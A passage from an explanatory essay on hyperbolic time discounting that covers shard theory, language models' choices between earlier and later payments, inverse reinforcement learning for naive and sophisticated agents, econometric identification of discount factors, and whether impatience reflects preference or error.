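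They admit that they can't satisfactorily explain why near and distant choices should activate different shards. This gap is serious because the theory could have explained the results just as easily if people had waited for the $505 tomorrow but taken the $500 in a year. Rubinstein's rule at least predicts the direction, since a delay of 365 days seems much like one of 366.

Differences in how people learn about present and future money might fill this gap. People learn about money they have now mostly by spending it, which is quickly rewarding. They may learn about money a year away mostly by talking about plans, and parents and teachers tend to approve of patient plans. This is close to Strotz's idea that upbringing teaches people to plan as if they discounted exponentially. It would also fit Pope and Turner's conjecture that many biases are convergent, meaning that ordinary human learning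 tends to produce them in everyone. But this explanation is a guess, and testing it would require specifying which histories of reward should weaken or reverse the pattern.

### Whether genes could build in a discount function

Turner published part of the case for a learned bias in July 2022, two months before the essay on shard theory. An engineer who wants a neural network to care about trees cannot write code before training that picks out the network's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where in the network it will form. Turner argues that the same problem applies to the genome. A person's genes are in place before the person learns anything, so they cannot contain instructions for connecting a fear response to whichever neurons will later represent death.

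The genome can connect circuits to the senses because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places, so it could specify a crude detector for cute faces. But Turner thinks it cannot specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about a sunk cost or a probability. Even if most people stored a concept in roughly the same region, a circuit that relied on that location would fail in some of them. People born blind, for instance, develop very different functional areas and still care about other people. Turner concludes that genes supply fairly simple machinery for learning and reward, and that biases result from the learning. In a later exchange, Turner said that evolution could not directly select for following a particular discounting scheme.

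Turner's argument applies to any inherited function that would take a sum of money and a date and return a present value, because dollars and months are learned concepts. It is much weaker against discounting inside the learning machinery. A circuit can multiply each prediction of reward by γ without identifying the reward, and the experiments on dopamine neurons suggest that animals have such a circuit. The argument is therefore compatible with inherited discounting over seconds.

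An evolutionary psychologist objected to shard theory on the grounds that human values are heritable. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, which means that genetic differences account for about half of the variation between people. Other studies have found that political attitudes and delay discounting are heritable. The psychologist added that heritability tends to rise as people grow up, whereas shard theory seems to imply that learning should gradually outweigh the influence of genes.

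Turner answered that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have built in any mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are initially connected. Pope said he had always assumed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, and that shard theory is about how they do so. Another researcher pointed out that heritability could rise with age even if people learn their values, because people with different inherited tastes take time to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them.

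This answer works, at least for discounting. Nearly every mechanism proposed for the hyperbolic pattern would make the discount rate k heritable. If genes affect memory, for example, they will affect how well people foresee a reward or combine an amount with a delay, and so how impatient they appear. Evidence from twin studies that genes make some people more patient than others therefore doesn't establish that anyone inherits a discount function.

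Other critics replied that evolution can influence a learned concept indirectly, through a proxy. A newly hatched chick has a simple circuit that responds to large moving things nearby. These are usually its parents, so the chick learns to recognise and follow them, although it can also become attached to a human. Similarly, hunger and other bodily signals are much older than the cortex, and learned ideas about food could become linked to them. Turner accepted that the essay should have said more about these older systems. But the chick can see its proxy, and the argument had always allowed for proxies that an animal can see. Turner could not think of a proxy that would reliably pick out an abstract concept such as being cheated, and asked for evidence that one had evolved.

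The evolutionary psychologist thought that Turner was mistaking ignorance of a mechanism for proof that none exists. Biologists cannot fully explain how genes build a hand either. Turner replied that animals would look well adapted whether their genes targeted concepts or only the sights and smells that usually go with them, so the success of evolution does not settle the question. Turner eventually lowered the estimated chance that the genome can access several such concepts from 8 percent to 3 percent, partly because of research on chicks' pecking, which had seemed innate until scientists traced it to movements that develop inside the egg.

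That figure seems overconfident for an argument about what evolution could not find, but the dispute matters less for discounting than for fear of death. The smell of food is a good sign that a meal is seconds away. Both sides agree that genes could build a circuit that strengthens the response to such cues, which would make an animal impatient for food it can sense. Such a circuit would help to explain why people give in to sweets they see in a shop, but not why someone prefers a written offer of $500 today to one of $505 tomorrow.

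Turner's argument also concerns where a discount function could come from. Even if people don't inherit one, they might learn one, for example in a finance course that teaches them to calculate present values. Ruling out an inherited formula therefore would not show that people lack an explicit weight for delay.

### Discounting by language models

Researchers can use language models to study systems that start without any rule for discounting money. A language model learns by predicting text, most of it written by people, and developers then train it further to give useful answers. Neither step specifies how much less a payment is worth if it arrives in six months.

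Some language models nevertheless choose as if they discounted hyperbolically. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers had models choose between $1,000 immediately and other sums 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would choose half the time, then divided $1,000 by that sum to get the delay's weight. A sum of $1,600, for example, gives a weight of 0.625. A hyperbola closely fitted the weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across a range of models, the larger the model, the better a hyperbola fitted its weights and the worse an exponential curve did.

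*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used smaller sums, with later payments of around $25, $55 or $85, and found much less orderly choices. For most models, including several that reason at length before answering, the effect of the delay and the premium on the chance of waiting did not match any normal form of discounting.

Studies also disagree about how patient models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models discounted less steeply, with k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. The studies used different models and questions, but results were unstable even within the second study. Prompting a 4-billion-parameter model to reason step by step made it more biased towards the present, while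 the same change made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models took account of a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, but the money was needed within one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, picked the useless later payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Raising that payment to $500,000 made almost no difference, which would be odd if the model were multiplying amounts by a weight. Several of the most capable models they tested chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

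The researchers could also examine and change the small model's internal states much more precisely than anyone can change a human brain. The model processes text in a series of layers. At layer 26, where the signal was easiest to read, they could tell with 99 percent accuracy whether the model favoured the short or the long term, but changing the state there had only a weak effect on its answers. Interventions worked best at layers 19 to 22, and adding a suitable pattern of activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust claims about explicit discounting that rest on reading internal states alone.

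This experiment shows that something inside the model affects its preference for the short or long term. But the experiment does not identify a discount weight, which would have to depend on the delay and not on the amount.

It is also unclear what a model's patience would mean, since the model never gets the money. *EconEvals* (2025) explicitly asks the model to choose on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum up to five years later. A sensible answer depends on the user's finances and on interest rates, so poor arithmetic could look like impatience. The researchers therefore ran a separate test of whether a model could correctly apply a given interest rate.

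The largest problem is that the training text almost certainly includes descriptions of Thaler's survey and the experiments that followed, as well as many remarks by people who would rather have their money now. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a bias towards the present as a robust theme in research on such choices, so a model that learned to predict this literature could reproduce the bias by imitation. Imitation would also explain why the hyperbola fits larger models better, since they are better at predicting what people write.

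Language models therefore give Turner's view some support, because they show that a system can come to choose hyperbolically without starting with a rule to do so. They cannot show that people learned the pattern, since the models may have copied it from people who already had it. A more informative experiment would remove people's choices between earlier and later rewards from the training text, teach the model about delayed rewards in some other way, and test whether it still chose hyperbolically.

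## How preferences are inferred under an assumed discount function

Someone who joins a gym and never goes may dislike exercise, or may want to exercise and keep putting it off. The attendance record fits both explanations, but the right advice would be opposite in the two cases. Any method for inferring preferences from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how people turn preferences into choices. Most assume, among other things, that people discount exponentially.

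### From rewards to choices and back

A reinforcement learning program starts with a reward function R, which gives a number for each action in each state (the agent's situation at a given moment), and learns to maximize total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with the actions and looks for the reward function behind them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) sets out this problem for agents with any discount function. An agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a behavioural model f maps each reward function to the policy that an agent with those rewards would follow. The researcher observes π and looks for the reward functions for which f(R) = π.

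One of the most common behavioural models is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent usually picks the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when more is at stake. The probability of taking action a in state s is

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state and τ measures the noise. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. With only two actions, this is the same formula that researchers use to estimate k from choices between payments.

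The discount function enters through Q. If an action is certain to bring rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at successive steps, then

Q = r₀ + D(1)r₁ + D(2)r₂ + …

Most work on IRL sets D(t) = γ^t.

To invert the model, the researcher compares how often the agent takes two actions in the same state. The Boltzmann rule gives

ln[P(a | s)/P(b | s)] = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]/τ,

so the choice frequencies reveal differences in Q. The last step is to undo the discounting. Suppose someone can see a film tonight or go to a concert in three days, and picks each half of the time. The two values of Q must be equal, so R(film) = D(3) × R(concert). If the researcher assumes a hyperbola with k = 0.2 per day, D(3) is 0.625 and the concert must be worth 1.6 times as much as the film. If the researcher assumes no discounting, the two are worth the same. The observed choices are identical in both cases, and the whole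 difference comes from the assumed discount function.

### Buying a gym membership

The phrase "acts as well as possible afterwards" in the definition of Q is clear enough for an exponential discounter, who will still agree with today's plan tomorrow. For anyone else, the value of an action today depends on what they will do later and on whether they can foresee it.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent deciding whether to use a gym. At the first step, the agent can buy a membership or go home. If it buys one, it can then exercise or go home, and if it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. The discount function is D(t) = 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic with k = 1 per step.

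| Plan | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home immediately | 0 | Not available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to join and exercise. Once the agent has joined, the effort is immediate and no longer seems worth it.

The outcome depends on the kind of agent. A resolute agent sticks to the preferences it had at the start, so it joins and exercises. A naive agent makes the best plan by its current preferences at every step, without foreseeing that they will change, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never joins. All three have the same rewards and discount function. Skalse and Abate prove that the distinction disappears under exponential discounting, where all three behave optimally. They leave open which kind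 is most like a human.

Suppose a researcher sees only the behaviour and assumes exponential discounting without noise. The naive agent pays for a membership and gets nothing from it, which no exponential discounter with these rewards would do. The researcher would have to conclude that the agent enjoys buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind paying for them. The sophisticated agent's behaviour is easier to explain but just as misleading, because it matches that of someone who doesn't think exercise is worth the trouble, or who has a γ below about 0.59.

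Boltzmann noise weakens these patterns but doesn't remove them. With τ = 1, the naive agent joins 73 percent of the time but exercises only 27 percent of the time after joining. The sophisticated agent joins 27 percent of the time.

A small change to the gym would make the sophisticated agent easier to recognise. If going home carried a penalty of 2, members who had joined would prefer exercising (−1) to going home (−2). The sophisticated agent would foresee this and join, since the full plan is still worth 1 at the start. An exponential discounter would have no reason to want the penalty, because it only makes one of the agent's options worse.

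### Inferring preferences and discounting together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to allow for such agents. It inferred what an agent wanted and how it discounted at the same time. The agents walked around a small grid of streets to find a meal at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gave one amount of utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut could be tempting even if the café gave more utility in total.

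The value of an action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, was

EU_d(s,a) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU_(d+1)(s′,a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. A naive agent predicts a′ from its present point of view, with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ with a delay of zero, because that is how it will see the choice when the time comes. Both then choose by the Boltzmann rule.

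Evans and colleagues described each possible agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants were open, its k, its noise and its type: naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. They gave every such combination θ a prior probability and applied Bayes' rule,

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

In one scenario, the agent takes the shortest route towards the café, passes a donut shop on the way, and stops to eat donuts. If it had wanted donuts from the start, it could have gone to a nearer branch. Two explanations fit well under the model when the agent knew the area. Its choices may have been very noisy, or it may have been naive and liked the café somewhat more than donuts. If it had liked the café much more, it would have walked past the donut shop. In another scenario, the agent takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop, as a sophisticated agent would.

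In a third scenario, which combined three outings, the agent ate donuts on two of them. The model assigned a 59 percent probability to the agent preferring the café. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and could account for the one trip to the café only as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgements. They first told 120 people that the agent knew the area and had gone to the café before, then had them rate four explanations of its latest route. People rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, highest. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that background. They gave temptation less often than they said that the agent was mistaken about what was open or preferred a particular branch. The model also ranked temptation lower. In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three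 outings, and 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café.

The closeness of 54 and 59 percent is limited evidence of agreement, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. The 54 percent also had a margin of error of 7 points either way, so people may have been evenly split. There was no right answer to check against, because the agent was a figure on a map, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work. Their results do show that people readily explain a choice by temptation and don't simply assume that someone likes best what they choose most often. But the model could represent temptation only as hyperbolic discounting, so it could not have identified another mechanism as responsible.

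### Inferring the discount function when the rewards are known

Few researchers have followed up this work with hyperbolic agents. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, turned the problem around by assuming that the researcher knows the rewards and wants to find the discount function. They started from Sozou's account of an unknown hazard, which gives

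D(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a),

where a and b describe the chooser's initial beliefs about the hazard rate.

The method uses the moments at which an agent switched from one action to another. The two actions must be equally good at those moments, so the method finds the a and b that bring the two values of Q as close together as possible at every observed switch. It was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent could spend its income or invest it at a fluctuating interest rate. In the other, it moved a point along a line, with a small reward nearby in one direction and a large reward further away in the other. In both tasks, the difference between the two values of Q was smallest near the a and b that had generated the data. A study of people was planned next but had not yet been done.

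If the task can go on forever, the method requires *a* to be greater than 1, which excludes the simple hyperbola, where *a* = 1. An agent that received one unit of reward at every step and discounted by 1/(1 + t) would value the stream at 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Skalse and Abate avoid the same problem by mainly considering environments that must end after a certain number of steps.

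A more serious limitation for studying people is that the agent in this model is resolute. It always measures delay from the start of the task and becomes more patient as it survives, like the person in Sozou's account who learns from having waited safely. On the line, the simulated agent first went to the small reward and later set off for the large one. Someone who joins a gym and then stays at home becomes less patient, and apart from noise, no values of a and b would make a resolute agent do that.

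### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and Abate's main results concern the ideal case, in which a researcher has unlimited observations and knows the agent's type, its noise and its exact discount function. The results also require the environment to be episodic, meaning it ends within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does.

Even this researcher cannot recover the reward function. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ lead a naive agent with Boltzmann noise to follow exactly the same policy if and only if

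Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where Φ(s) is some number for each state. The same is true of sophisticated agents, with Q calculated their way. The reason is that the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences between actions. Subtracting the same amount from the value of every action in a state multiplies each e^(Q/τ) by the same factor, which cancels. Skalse and Abate also prove that for every choice of Φ there is a reward function that produces the shift, so the data always fit infinitely many. They could not extend this exact description to resolute agents, whose values depend on the time as well as the state.

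This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of how the same agent will behave in the same environment, because all the reward functions that fit predict the same behavior. It matters when the researcher wants to use the inferred rewards with another discount function, for example to advise the gym member, because advice that copied the member's own discounting would be to buy a membership and not go.

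The proof adds a different amount to each reward. Suppose an agent chooses between an outcome now and another in three days, and D(3) is 0.625. Adding any amount x to the immediate reward and x/0.625 to the later one changes both values of Q by x, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. In the table, x is −50.

| Reward function | Rewards, now against in 3 days | Values under the hyperbola, k = 0.2 per day | Values under γ = 0.99 per day |
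|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 against 60 | 50.0 against 37.5 | 50.0 against 58.2 |
| Second | 0 against −20 | 0.0 against −12.5 | 0.0 against −19.4 |

With τ = 10, the hyperbolic agent takes the immediate outcome 78 percent of the time under both reward functions. But a patient adviser using γ = 0.99 would recommend waiting under the first reward function and taking the immediate outcome under the second.

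In its general form, the theorem compares the agent's discount function D₁ with the one that the researcher wants to use, D₂. Let f and g be any of the three Boltzmann models (resolute, naive or sophisticated). If an environment has n states, no episode can last more than n − 1 steps. Unless D₁ and D₂ agree at every delay up to n − 1, there is some episodic environment in which every reward function R₁ has a counterpart R₂ such that

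f(R₁) = f(R₂) under D₁, but g(R₁) ≠ g(R₂) under D₂.

If D₂ is exponential, the counterpart can be chosen so that even the best policy is different. No amount of data from a hyperbolic discounter in that environment would then be enough to find the best policy for an exponential one.

That theorem only guarantees that some troublesome environment exists. Another covers nearly all episodic environments, at the price of a stronger condition on the discount functions: D₁ and D₂ must differ at a delay of one step. The environment only has to contain a state, other than the end, that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action. The gym qualifies, because the agent decides whether to become a member. Applying the construction from the proof gives a counterpart like this one:

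| Event | Original reward | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home without buying | 0 | 0 |

The counterpart adds 20 to the reward for joining and subtracts 40 from the reward for whatever the member does next. The hyperbolic agent gives the next step a weight of one half, so the two changes cancel and it behaves at every step as it did under the original rewards. For an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the 40 counts as 36, so the value of joining and exercising falls from 8.9 to −7.1. This person should join and exercise under the original rewards but stay at home under the counterpart.

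The same theorem applies to exponential discounters if, for example, the agent discounts with γ = 0.9 and the researcher wants the best policy for γ = 0.99. But the researcher can still infer the best policy for an exponential discounter's own γ from the data, and the agent will not later regret that policy. No single γ matches a hyperbolic discounter at every delay.

How much this matters in practice depends on what else the researcher knows. The counterpart in the table describes someone who loves signing up for a gym and hates everything that follows, even going home. A researcher using common sense would consider that very unlikely, but the theorems do not show how many plausible reward functions remain.

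They also concern a single environment, and changing the environment can remove the ambiguity. In the earlier example, suppose the researcher moves the later outcome from three days away to six. The hyperbolic agent with τ = 10 would then choose the immediate outcome 91 percent of the time under the first reward function and 71 percent under the second. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity for agents that discount exponentially. Laboratory experiments on discounting routinely vary delays in this way, but someone who learns about people from their browsing or shopping usually can't.

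### Assuming the wrong discount function

So far the researcher has known the right discount function. If the assumed function is wrong, the error passes directly into the inferred rewards. As the film and the concert showed, the researcher divides the present value revealed by the person's choices by the assumed weight. If the value of the immediate outcome is known, then

inferred reward = true reward × D_true(t)/D_assumed(t).

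The table applies this to a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day and an outcome whose true value to them is 60 units.

| Assumed discount function | Inferred reward, 3 days away | 10 days away | 30 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, k = 0.2 per day (correct) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.1 per day | 49 | 40 | 34 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 per day | 39 | 22 | 12 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.855 per day | 60 | 96 | 942 |

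The exponential in the last row fits the person's choices perfectly at three days, but at thirty days it makes the outcome look almost sixteen times as valuable as it is. Under this exponential, a person would hardly care about anything a month away, so this person's concern can be explained only by a very high value for the outcome. The exponentials in the two rows above err in the opposite direction. They assume too little impatience, which makes distant outcomes seem less important to the person than they are.

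Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a mostly accurate behavioural model is not always enough for mostly accurate inferences. No margin of error in the discount rate is safe for every reward function, even if the researcher is right that the person discounts exponentially. Suppose someone with γ = 0.95 per step chooses between 100 units now and 103 at the next step. The later outcome has a present value of 97.85, so they tend to choose the first. A researcher who assumes γ = 0.99 will infer that the later outcome is worth 97.85/0.99, or about 98.8, which is less than the immediate one. The inferred rewards therefore imply that a person with γ = 0.99 should take the immediate outcome, when under the true rewards they should wait.

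The same reversal occurs whenever the immediate reward lies between γ_true times and γ_assumed times the later one. This range narrows as the assumed rate approaches the true one, but any error leaves some range. A small error in γ does little damage over a single step, because it reverses only choices between options of nearly equal value, but it compounds with delay. With the same two rates, the inferred reward is 96 percent of the true one at a delay of one step, 66 percent at ten and 29 percent at thirty.

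According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested IRL in simulations with many models of human irrationality and also found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model improves. A more accurate discount function therefore helps, provided that the person's behaviour comes from a discount function at all.

### The same problem in economics

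Economists met this problem earlier, in dynamic discrete choice models of decisions such as when to retire or whether to have children. In these models, a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, and each choice affects the situations they face later. The person also has temporary reasons for preferring some options that the economist cannot observe. The choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule under the usual assumption about how these reasons are distributed.

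John Rust showed in 1994 that choices in such models do not reveal the discount factor γ. The reason is easiest to see in an example. A student can study or take a job this year, and studying improves the student's prospects next year by an amount F. With τ = 1,

ln[P(study)/P(job)] = u + γF,

where u is how much more the student enjoys studying than working. Suppose half of all students choose to study and F is 10. If γ is 0, then u is 0, and students are indifferent between the two activities and ignore the future. If γ is 0.95, then u is −9.5, and they dislike studying but do it for the sake of next year. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly, as does every description in between.

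Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much the data leave undetermined. Once the economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen reasons for people's choices, and the utility of one reference option now and in future, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the choices. But with a different discount factor, some set of utilities would also fit. So, as Charles Manski had already pointed out, for any forward-looking person there is a completely short-sighted one who would make the same choices.

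This holds even though several of the assumptions make the economist's task easier. For example, the economist assumes that people know the true probability of each possible consequence of their actions, and that the reasons the economist can't observe in one period are independent of those in the next.

The result is closely related to Skalse and Abate's, because the reference option's utility can be chosen freely in each state, just like Φ(s). Economists often set it to zero, which doesn't affect how well the model fits the data but can change its predictions about what people would do under a new policy.

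Many economists set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95. Others look for something that changes a person's future prospects without changing what they enjoy now, which economists call an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25 percent of their costs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, then paid the full cost until spending reached $5,726. A prescription should be just as useful to a patient at $1,500 in total spending as at $2,400, but a forward-looking patient who is close to the limit late in the year has a reason to buy less. A short-sighted patient would not cut back until the price rose.

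Economists had widely assumed that one such restriction would determine the discount factor, γ. Abbring and Daljord proved that it generally narrows γ to a list of separate values, and in one of their examples both 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. People may respond weakly to a change in their future because they care little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. The size of the difference also depends on γ, since it includes the more distant future, so more than one value of γ can produce the observed response. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something for good, only one value fits the data.

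Evans and colleagues' donut example relied on a similar restriction. They first assumed that the two branches of the chain were equally good, so the agent's decision to pass one and stop at the other had to have another cause, such as temptation. When they dropped this assumption in their second experiment, the agent might instead have simply preferred the farther branch. This second explanation became possible because the researchers had stopped assuming part of the answer, not because the agent's route had become less informative.

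Other assumptions can also identify the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), for example, uses economic theory to restrict the shape of the payoff function. The result depends on the assumed form of the noise too. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if the economist assumes almost nothing about the distribution of people's unseen reasons, any discount factor between 0 and 1 can fit. An estimate of k or γ from everyday behaviour therefore depends partly on assumptions such as the Boltzmann rule, which researchers often choose for convenience.

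Present bias adds another unknown. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters, who discount with a one-time penalty β and a long-run factor γ. With two exclusion restrictions, only a limited number of pairs of β and γ usually fit the data. But in the paper's simulations of a simple three-period model, realistic amounts of data determined the product βγ well and β and γ separately poorly.

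This is a problem because people with the same product βγ can value the distant future very differently. A person with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 gives the next period a weight of 0.594, and so does a person with β = 0.66 and γ = 0.9. Two periods ahead, their weights are still similar, at 0.588 and 0.535. Thirty periods ahead, the first person values a reward at 44 percent of its full value and the second at 3 percent.

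Abbring and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the kind of evidence economists have used. Exclusion restrictions show how strongly people respond to the future, but the defining feature of present bias is that people reverse their preferences. They suggest looking for people who pay to limit their own later choices, as the sophisticated agent would by joining a gym that charged for missed sessions. To their knowledge, no one had yet formally used such evidence to estimate this kind of model.

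## When the curve fits but the mechanism is wrong

Suppose someone says that $100 in ten weeks is worth $50 to them now. A researcher who fits a hyperbola to that answer gets k = (100/50 − 1)/10 = 0.1 per week. But four people could give the same answer for very different reasons.

### Four people with the same k

The impatient person cares less about later rewards, and gives a reward ten weeks away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1 × 10), or one half.

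Some people would be happy to wait but are not sure the money will come. If they expect a hazard rate of 0.1 per week, and are uncertain about that rate in the way Sozou assumed, they put the chance of receiving money due in ten weeks at one half.

The forecaster is patient and trusts the payer, but is unsure how much the $100 will be worth to them when it arrives. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, with a prior mean of zero and noise growing at α = 0.1 per week, the forecaster's estimate of the value of a payment ten weeks away averages half the true value.

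The freelancer earns the $100 from a ten-week job, then goes another ten weeks without income before the next offer. That averages $5 a week, the same as an immediate $50 every ten weeks.

Asking about other delays would not tell these four people apart, because each values $100 in t weeks at 100/(1 + 0.1t) dollars. All four would value $100 in thirty weeks at $25, for example. Their answers differ only when something besides the delay changes. The table's first three result columns show what each person would then give for the $100 in ten weeks. The last column concerns a choice between $60 in twenty weeks and $100 in thirty. Today, all four prefer the $100, which they value at $25, to the $60, which they value at $20, and someone offers to make that choice binding.

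| Person | Payment guaranteed | Benefits made clear | Gap between jobs grows to 40 weeks | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient person | $50 | $50 | $50 | Worth up to $5 today, if they expect to switch |
| Doubter | $100 | $50 | $50 | Not needed |
| Forecaster | $50 | Up to $100 | $50 | Unwelcome |
| Freelancer | $50 | $50 | $80 | Not needed |

The impatient person will want the $60 when it comes due, since the $100 will then seem worth only $50. The doubter will still choose the $100, because twenty weeks without a loss will have raised its value to $75. The freelancer will too, because another ten weeks' work brings in an extra $40, or $4 a week, which is more than the $2.50 a week that always finishing the long job averages. The forecaster may well switch to the $60, and wants to stay free to do so.

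Suppose an AI assistant has to choose between $60 today and $100 in ten weeks for one of these people. On the fitted curve, the $100 is worth $50 today, so an assistant that copies the person's choices will take the $60.

Taking the $60 is right for the freelancer, who would earn $6 a week by taking $60 every ten weeks and $5 a week by working for the $100. It is wrong for the forecaster, who would wait if they knew what the $100 would be worth. Whether it is right for the doubter depends on whether the payer is reliable, which we can't tell from the doubter's choices. It satisfies the impatient person's preference today, but twenty weeks earlier they would have chosen the $100. So the same advice isn't justified for all four people, even though the curve fits their choices equally well.

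More than one mechanism may also operate in the same person. Someone might think the $100 payment has an 80 percent chance of arriving and also underestimate its worth by counting only 62.5 percent of its true value. They would value it at 0.8 × 0.625 × $100 = $50. A guarantee would raise this to $62.50, a clear view of the benefits would raise it to $80, and both together would raise it to $100. So a test can show that one mechanism contributes without showing that it is the only one. A test may also affect more than one mechanism, since a written guarantee could make the payment easier to imagine.

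### Is the impatience a preference or an error?

Gabaix and Laibson distinguish a person's revealed preferences, which their choices express, from their true preferences. In their model, imperfect foresight makes the revealed preferences impatient even though the true ones are patient. They conclude that this kind of discounting has no normative weight, because it would disappear if the person were fully informed. The person would agree, and would say that they have no time preference if asked to describe their preferences.

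Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits a discount function to this person's choices correctly recovers the person's utility function, apart from its scale and zero point, and predicts the probability of every choice. The researcher's only mistake is to think that the discount function describes something the person wants.

As early as 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so future pleasures look smaller to us than they are. His evidence was that past pleasures seem to shrink in the same way, which a preference for sooner rewards would not explain.

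Gabaix and Laibson suggest several everyday examples. Students may choose a subject because they will enjoy it soon and give too little thought to where it leads. A worker may see that a raise increases this year's income without realising that it will also lift later pay, which can make the raise worth about ten times as much as this year's increase. In such cases it seems natural to say the person made an error and help them correct it.

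### The objection that there is no inner chooser

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise a broader strategy in economics, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman called preference purification. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent would form consistent preferences.

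One example is an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

Read and van Leeuwen's snack study raises the same problem. People chose a snack for the following week either after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier. Those who chose later were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the snack would arrive at the same time. Being hungry now is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't show that the choice after lunch was the true preference.

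Even a perfect reasoner might not have a fixed preference between two options. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do, but this may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, and SuperReasoner feels drawn to whatever is at the front, taking it breaks no rule of good reasoning. SuperReasoner could invent a fixed ranking to be consistent, but it would make little sense to call that Joe's real preference.

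The impatient person similarly prefers the $100 when both payments are far off and the $60 when it is close. They would be equally consistent if they always chose the $100 or always chose the $60, so consistency alone doesn't give an economist a reason to call the first preference rational and the second a lapse.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest, which is a matter of arithmetic and not of how they feel. Any error the doubter makes is of the same kind, because there are facts about how reliable the payer is. So are some of the forecaster's errors, such as misunderstanding how much a pension will pay. But there may be no fixed fact about how much something will matter to the person, since that can depend on what they come to care about.

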